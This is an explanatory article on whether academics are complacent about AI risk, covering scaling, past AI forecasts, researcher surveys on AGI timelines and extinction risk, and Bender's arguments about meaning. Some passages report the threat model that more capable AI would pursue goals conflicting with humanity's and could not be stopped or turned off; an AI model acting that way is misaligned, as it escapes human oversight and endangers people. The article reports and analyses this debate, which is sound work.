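# Academic complacency about AI risk and the dispute between AI deflationists and those who expect steep scaling

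## The dispute and its terms

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) can do, how quickly it will improve and how much danger it poses. *Deflationists* hold that AI systems are much less capable, or will stay much less consequential, than their makers and admirers say. People who take the *steep-scaling view* expect AI abilities to keep rising fast as computing power, data and research effort grow, perhaps to human level and beyond within years. Many deflationists work in universities, and their critics accuse them of complacency, above all about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Deflationists reject the charge and say that people who believe the industry are complacent.

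### Language models and scaling

Most of the argument concerns language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength (the "weights"). Developers break a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of that text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Grammar, facts and habits of argument all help in predicting the next token, so the weights come to reflect a good deal of each. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according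 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

Pre-training produces a program that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that follows instructions. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming it can depend on whether the answer is correct, so a correct solution is rewarded whether or not it resembles anything a person wrote. The well-known complaint that language models are "stochastic parrots" therefore fits pre-training better than reinforcement learning. Many models now also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers connect them to browsers, files and other software so that they can work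 through long tasks as "agents".

"Scaling" means improving models by using more weights, more data and more compute, the amount of calculation it takes to train or run a model. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the way prediction error falls as these inputs grow. Compute for the largest training runs has risen about fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that, if this continued to 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times the compute they had at the time of writing. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of somewhere between two and six each year.

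Ambiguity about what "scaling" includes and what it improves complicates the dispute. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used, so someone who says scaling has stalled may mean only pre-training, while someone who disagrees means all three. A formula can forecast the prediction error of a model that nobody has built yet, but prediction error is different from ability. Concluding that the model will do competent legal work or original science takes a further inference, which deflationists dispute much more than they dispute the formula.

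### Earlier promises

AI had a record of missed deadlines long before language models. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the research institute RAND, and argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on a body, a situation and background know-how that nobody can write out as rules. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of the field had delivered the impact its founders had promised. Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the possibilities a program must search multiply so quickly as a problem grows that methods which work on toy problems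 fail on real ones. Support for AI research at most British universities shrank afterwards. A second boom in the 1980s, built on "expert systems" of hand-written rules, faded too. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Dreyfus was criticizing programs that follow explicit rules, and it is an open question how much of the critique applies to networks that learn from examples.

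When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, dismissiveness about language models was still the norm, as Samuel Hammond recalls in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction. The most ambitious single project of the expert-systems era received roughly $500 million over a decade. By the time of the review, the largest technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues treat that spending as a signal of real conviction, but a compromised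 one, because the firms that spend the most also make the boldest forecasts and may be spending for fear of a rival. Past failures in AI are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but they are weaker evidence about whether present methods will work, because both the methods and the funding have changed.

### Four claims that come apart

People who argue about AI tend to conflate claims about ability, pace, limits and danger. Ability is what present systems can do and how reliably, and pace is how fast that will improve. Claims about limits concern whether something fixed in principle, such as a theorem or the nature of creativity, permanently prevents machines from achieving certain things. Each kind of claim needs different evidence. Tests of existing systems can settle claims about ability, but trend lines can't settle whether a limit exists in principle. Danger depends on the system,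 who uses it, what they connect it to and how well others can defend themselves.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But the opinions within a cluster do not logically entail one another, and several of the best-known participants in the dispute do not fit the pattern.

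Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the most prominent critic of language models, fits it worst. Language models are not delivering the revolution their developers promised and probably never will, Marcus said at an event that Axios reported in *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as able as people across most intellectual work, could. So the doubt attaches to one technology and leaves machines in general alone. Someone who knew only this much might expect Marcus to be relaxed about the risks. Yet Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, calls for a pause in building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust. The reasoning is that today's models are too unreliable rather than too smart, and that people are handing them power over the world anyway. Marcus thinks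 extinction unlikely, because humans are resilient, widely dispersed and would fight back, but takes seriously the prospect of AI-generated pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure: "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

In September 2026, two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposed to outlaw superhuman AI. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus opposed a permanent ban on such research as too broad, but supported a dedicated AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause lasting years. Later that month, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he argued against leaving safety to the companies.

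Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a longtime co-author, break the pattern at a different point. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July 2026, in a talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He granted that abilities in software engineering and AI research are advancing very rapidly, but he and Kapoor expect the effects to follow slowly, as firms, professions and laws reorganise over decades. The claim about pace therefore has two parts, how fast abilities improve and how fast their effects spread. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about the people they label economic skeptics, who can expect AGI soon and still expect the economy to change late. On danger, Narayanan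 and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, worry less about the speed of development because they think both benefits and risks arise in deployment, where institutions have many chances to intervene.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, has much of Marcus's low opinion of language models but little of the alarm. LeCun argues that they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan, and said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) records LeCun's estimate of p(doom) as 0% and Hinton's as about 50%. The paper takes these figures from a list that a campaign group keeps, and describes them as guesstimates. Still, a gap that wide between two people with such similar training is hard to explain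 by one of them not knowing how the systems work.

People who expect steep progress also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists him among industry leaders who have mentioned a p(doom) of about 10 to 25%. The investor Marc Andreessen also expects intelligence to take off, but in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) he dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and wants nothing.

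| | Ability now | Pace | Limit in principle | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Often impressive, never trustworthy | Language models will probably disappoint | None for machines as such | Extinction unlikely, catastrophe a real risk |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Real, with reliability lagging | Fast for methods, decades for effects | Mostly external bottlenecks | Manageable through resilience |
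| LeCun | Missing essential parts of intelligence | Several years to a decade or more | For language models only | p(doom) of 0% |
| Amodei | High | Very fast | None expected at human level | p(doom) of about 10–25% |
| Andreessen | High | Very fast | None expected at human level | Little from AI itself |

Nobody in the table thinks it is impossible in principle for a machine to match people. Others do, and they appeal to mathematical theorems or to some version of Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine only does what people know how to order it to do. Even if they are right, the risk depends on where the limit falls. A limit on creativity, for example, would offer little protection against a program that breaks into a power grid by methods anyone can look up.

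### Deflationism about ability and about minds

Philosophers use "deflationism" for a different doctrine. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, apply it to the view that language models have no beliefs, desires, understanding, consciousness or other mental states. Their "inflationists" attribute at least some mental states to the models. Neither view implies a particular level of capability. Chess programs beat every human player, though hardly anyone thinks they want to win. A person can deny that language models have minds and still expect them to run laboratories by 2030.

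The topics do share some evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect cheating or memorised answers. Critics reason the same way about a model that solves a problem and then fails when someone rewords it slightly. Such failures count against both ability and mind, although a single one may prove little. For example, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues liken this to a limit of perception more than of thought.

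A separate argument, from causal history, is that training on human writing would make a model sound as if it had a mind whether or not it had one. This is a fair reason for caution about attributing minds to models, but a much weaker reason to doubt their abilities, because a correct proof is correct, and a working cyberattack works, however the model produced it. The history matters to ability only where it helps predict which tasks the model will fail. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither argument is decisive about minds. They defend a modest inflationism, on which it is acceptable to talk of models' knowledge and beliefs, but more caution is needed about consciousness.

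### What the charge of complacency asserts

Hammond makes a mild form of the accusation of complacency, comparing most people after ChatGPT to beachgoers who carry on as before while the sea recedes ahead of a tsunami. Many who now accept that a wave is coming, Hammond writes, still believe they can sit it out in a high-rise. Hammond attributes this to "exponential blindness", a habit of underestimating anything that keeps doubling.

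To call someone complacent about AI is to say that they are less concerned than the evidence available to them at the time warranted. Hindsight alone cannot establish this, since a forecaster who gave an event a one-in-ten chance is not proved wrong when it happens. People can also be complacent about events they consider unlikely. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11 even if they think such events improbable. An academic who puts the chance of dangerous AI within a decade at 10%, but acts as though it were zero, is complacent by their own estimate. One who puts it at 1% after examining the evidence carefully may be mistaken, but is not complacent unless the evidence plainly supported a higher figure. As Marcus shows, a low opinion of language models does not by itself make someone complacent.

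A charge of complacency also has to specify a hazard, because people can be anxious about one and careless about another. Deflationists direct the charge back at their critics by naming a different hazard. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that the greatest risk from AI is misplaced faith in brittle systems, and that talk of imminent superhuman machines feeds that faith. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, makes a related complaint about the alarm of September 2026, which followed a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks the panic and the utopian hype rest on the same bad metaphors. The deflationists' accusation has the same form as Hammond's, but the neglected danger is unreliability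 rather than runaway ability. Both accusations could be true, because a system can be too erratic to trust with a hospital's records and still be capable enough to help somebody make a pathogen.

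## What academics say when surveyed

Marcus, LeCun and Narayanan, the famous deflationists, disagree with one another, so they are a poor guide to whether academics in general are complacent. Since 2023, several teams have each surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. In three of the surveys below, about two-thirds or more of the respondents work in universities or research organisations. None of the surveys covers academia at large. The teams contacted people who publish on AI or work on it, so the results largely leave out academics in other fields, such as historians who think the whole thing is overblown.

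The survey results appear to contradict one another, mostly because their questions differ. Three-quarters of one sample doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, while half of another call AGI inevitable. In one survey only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but in another more than a third gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

### Doubts about current methods

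The best evidence for a deflationist majority is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scholarly societies. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, published that March. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

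The Decoder's headline and Live Science's article *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* both narrowed the question to language models. The question's phrase "current AI approaches" also covers robotics, image recognition and reinforcement learning, so the doubt is broader than the press reported. But the question is only about scaling, so a researcher who expected AGI by 2030 after one more good idea would have to answer "unlikely", as would one who thought AGI would never arrive.

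The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents. AAAI let respondents choose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who picked the topic because it interested them. Those who answered the reasoning questions strongly favored an older style of AI. About 62% of them thought that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and statements, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level.

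Field's survey of 111 experts, two-thirds of them academics, supports the same conclusion. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

People can hold this view of scaling and still be alarmed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4's release in 2023. Russell also co-chaired the ethics and safety chapter of the AAAI report. The chapter sets out the argument that machines more capable than people would very probably pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that we could not stop them. It adds that building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong.

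A researcher can consistently believe that scaling current methods will fail and that AGI will arrive anyway. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from 92 countries to a survey of AI researchers that University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. Some 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations. When asked whether AGI is "inevitable", 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents relied on their own definitions.

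### What the 3% measures

The UCL team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Hype drew 5.1% and existential risk 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology whose harms come from the way people deploy it. They offer the existential risk figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to long-term risks.

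The 3% figure doesn't show that the other 97% see no existential danger. Respondents had to pick one worry, so their answers don't show how likely they think the others are. Someone who saw a 10% chance of human extinction and a 95% chance of mass unemployment might well write "jobs".

The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the coders divided the answers. They filed "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable under disempowerment (1.0%), and "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety (1.6%). Worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act in line with human values, made up another 4.0%, and superintelligent or sentient AI 2.0%. Together the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could count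 in several. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Other worries also grow when categories are pooled. The four that concern how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) come to nearly a quarter of the answers. Existential risk is the chief worry of a minority on any count, though that minority may be a few times larger than 3%.

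In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

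Other results also show optimism mixed with worry. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, against 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Yet Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of the researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and only 29% were in favour. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them statistically by how much risk and benefit they saw. The largest group, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 20.6% of the scientists were plainly positive, 9.5% were sceptical, and just 0.2% were indifferent, which is the attitude that "complacency" most naturally suggests.

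### When they expect AGI

Dates are the least reliable of the survey results. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible cause is that the occupation group had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

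The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of success, while others gave the probability of success by fixed dates. For the same milestone, the first method put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Most respondents seem to have worked out a forecast on the spot, since people who already had one would have given much the same answer both ways.

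The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute is asking the same people new questions every month until 2028, so that it can check whose forecasts come true. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports an expert panel of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. LEAP also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Of the experts, 41 of the computer scientists and 54 of the economists are professors. They make up only a little over a quarter of the expert panel, so LEAP is better evidence of what people who know AI think than of what academics think.

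The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the published summary gives a different definition, which requires the system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year in which they would do so. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability at 80% and the year, if it does happen, at 2050. The superforecasters' median answers were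 80% and 2047.

The experts' dates apply only to the 80% of futures in which the panel comes to agree, and within those futures they give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, passing 50% only in the late 2050s. Multiplying medians like this is rough, but it shows the direction of the adjustment. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore a little too strong, but an expert who sees a one-in-five chance by 2039 can't reasonably treat AGI as a problem for the next generation.

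LEAP also has the clearest evidence that opinions have changed. In the summer of 2025 and again in wave 8, the institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts over nine months were modest, and three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Support for the most popular choice, a "technology of the century" like electricity, changed more. The share of experts who considered it the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

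The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The quarter of experts who expected most from AI forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the quarter who expected least forecast 10%.

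#### A disputed LEAP question

In the first LEAP wave, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and the institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But panelists had been asked what *percentage of panelists* would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, showed why such an answer is not a probability. Suppose someone asks what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. By then it will be obvious whether it has, so the sensible answer is close to 0% or 100%, and a person who thinks an eruption 51% likely gives the same answer as a person who is sure of it. By early December 2025 the institute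 had changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Wave 8's question about AGI also refers to what panelists will say, but respondents give the probability that most panelists will agree, which avoids the problem.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress, which the correction doesn't address. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. No option described stagnation, and Bouchard worried that this would anchor people to high expectations. Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that the phrase "best matching" lets respondents choose the slow scenario even if they expect something slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had *already* arrived.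 If so, the 28% includes both people who expect little progress and people who were impressed by AI's progress in 2025, so it can't measure how many experts are deflationists.

### Who answers, and when

Few of the researchers who receive these surveys complete them. The UCL team emailed 99,516 people and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. About 5% finished, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited. Bao and colleagues had a response rate of 8%, and Field estimates about 10%. AI Impacts had a somewhat higher rate, with 2,778 responses from roughly 20,000 invitations.

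A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but within each group, people with stronger feelings about AI may still have been more likely to take part. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some sceptics opted out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the AI Impacts questions and declined, partly because some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored the invitation, suspects that such surveys over-represent junior people, who have less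 email, and points out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has had funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe people out.

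The UCL team also had a viewpoint. O'Donovan and colleagues open their paper by criticising the AI safety field for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, and they object that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as forecasters. These views don't disqualify either team, but they help explain the question formats each chose. A question that allows only one worry is about the least likely to pick up concern about a risk that many people consider serious but unlikely. Asking for the probability of extinction is the most likely to do so, because it raises extinction with people who may never have thought about it and invites them to write a number. Small probability estimates are particularly unreliable. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1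 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples such as lightning strikes for comparison. Murphy regards this as a problem of measuring very small probabilities more than one of wording. Either way, the exact extinction figures in all of these surveys are too unreliable to carry much weight.

The answers are also old. Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in October 2023, although the journal version of the paper is dated October 2025. The UCL survey was answered in mid-2024, although its paper is dated March 2026. The AAAI survey was part of a study that ran from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. Most respondents therefore answered before the shift towards reinforcement learning and longer computation in 2025. How much their views have changed since is unknown. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for machines outperforming people at every task moved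 by one year. It then moved by 13 years in the single year after mid-2022, during which ChatGPT appeared. LEAP's wave 8 is the only survey here with answers from 2026, and it predates the mathematical results of that autumn.

### Academics and their colleagues

If academics were unusually complacent, they ought to differ from other people who know the technology. Field's survey allows a direct comparison. It asked respondents how far they agreed with a series of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averaged the answers by occupation:

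| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

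Academics and people in industry gave nearly the same answers. Both were lukewarm about most of the statements and fairly firm that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The safety researchers answered differently, but there were very few of them, apparently seven, since every one of their averages is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is unsurprising, since people who thought the danger imaginary would be unlikely to take up the work.

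Across the whole sample, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. These respondents may have been inconsistent, or they may hold something like Marcus's view that systems well short of AGI can do catastrophic damage.

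In the larger surveys, respondents' answers differ little by employer. Karanam reports that the share of UCL respondents who named existential risk was about the same in universities as in industry. Respondents from firms were more likely than academics to name hype as their chief worry, by 7% to 4%, though they were also more inclined to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made broadly similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Most of the groups had only 70 or so people, so LEAP could easily miss a small difference, but it should have detected a deep divide between universities and industry.

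The heads of the companies do stand out. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Dario Amodei expected AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The median LEAP expert's timeline is decades longer. Much of the apparent dispute between academia and industry is between a few executives and nearly everyone else who works on AI, including many people in industry.

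Researchers' main worries about AI vary more clearly with their beliefs about AGI than with their jobs. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Even among those who thought AGI inevitable, few worried most about catastrophe or loss of control.

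The typical academic in these surveys doubts that present methods will be enough but expects AGI eventually, and thinks AI will probably do more good than harm. He or she also accepts that AI's catastrophic risks deserve attention, but worries more about what people will do with the technology. These views fit some of the deflationists' claims about ability, but people who hold them still see reasons to worry. The charge of complacency applies better to the 42% of Field's respondents who thought AGI too distant to be worth worrying about, especially if their own estimates are close to the LEAP median. It is harder to tell from a questionnaire whether academics act on the concern they express. In the AAAI survey, 67.5% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety called the subject relevant or very relevant to their own research, but they had chosen to answer those questions, and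 the subject included privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophe.

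## The case that language models only imitate

Surveys show that many researchers doubt present methods, but not why. One reason people give is that a language model has learned only how people write, so it only imitates their competence. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, bases this case on an argument about meaning, while Gary Marcus bases it on the errors that models make. Neither argument depends on the other, since a model could make no errors and still not understand meaning, or understand a good deal and still make errors.

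### The octopus thought experiment

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, set out the argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. They define form as whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes, and meaning as the link between form and something outside language. In conversation, that something is the speaker's communicative intent, which is what they are trying to get across or get done. Understanding someone means working out their intent from their words. A language model's training text contains words but not the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of such text can teach a model to link the two.

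They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at spotting statistical patterns, and after listening long enough it can predict how B will reply to most of A's messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well because it resembles earlier small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how B's own attempt turned out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed how B tends to answer such messages, and a compliment on the idea will satisfy A. A supplies whatever meaning the reply has. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help turning them into a weapon.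 No stock reply will help, and the octopus can't devise a new one because it can't connect the words to bears or sticks.

The octopus in Bender and Koller's argument fails because it lacks information, not intelligence, since they allow it to be as intelligent as anyone likes. The argument therefore challenges scaling, because a bigger network trained on more text is only like a more intelligent octopus listening to the same cable.

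The octopus story has turned out to be a poor forecast. Current chatbots give sensible advice on how to fend off a bear with two sticks. The octopus had only overheard two people chatting, whereas the models' training text includes survival guides and physics textbooks. The way words for sticks and bears go together in that text carries a lot of information about how sticks and bears behave. Bender and Koller can reply that the model still doesn't know what a bear *is*. That may be true, but then the argument no longer predicts anything the model will fail to do.

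They argued that a system trained only on the source code of Java programs could never learn what the code does when it runs, but accepted that a system that could also interpret tests pairing inputs with outputs would have partial access to meaning. Developers now train many models on images as well as text and reward them for code that passes such tests, so the premise that a model is trained only on form no longer describes many of the systems in dispute.

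Researchers never agreed on the original premise either. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* cites a poll in which respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claimed

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper that is mostly about other things. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models had become too big, at a time when the largest had about 1.6 trillion weights. They objected to the energy use, citing an estimate that developing one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They also objected to undocumented training text that over-represents young people and rich countries, and recommended that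 developers collect only as much data as they can document.

The parrot appears in a passage on why readers mistake a model's output for meaningful text. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". They claim that the text has no intent to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's mind behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

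That is a strong claim about understanding, but it puts no limit on performance. The paper allows for models that write new sentences, since they recombine sequences rather than copy them whole. Bender and colleagues also didn't predict that progress would stop. They expected models to keep growing as long as larger models performed better, and they acknowledged striking gains on tests of language understanding, though they thought the models were in effect cheating on them.

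"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is hard to call complacent, whatever else it neglected, because it also described how the systems could do harm. It cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them", and it warned that extremists could fill recruitment boards with machine-written posts. The worry was that fluent text would circulate with nobody accountable for its truth.

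### Bender's argument in 2026

In a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) keeps the argument and puts more weight on conversation. Suppose one person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and another answers yes. The first concludes that the second recommends the umbrella, but the second can fairly protest that they never said so. Grammar and vocabulary give a listener only the conventional meaning of the words. People work out the rest together, each keeping track of what the other believes and wants. Readers do much the same with authors they have never met and, Bender holds, with machine-made text, which has no author's mind behind it.

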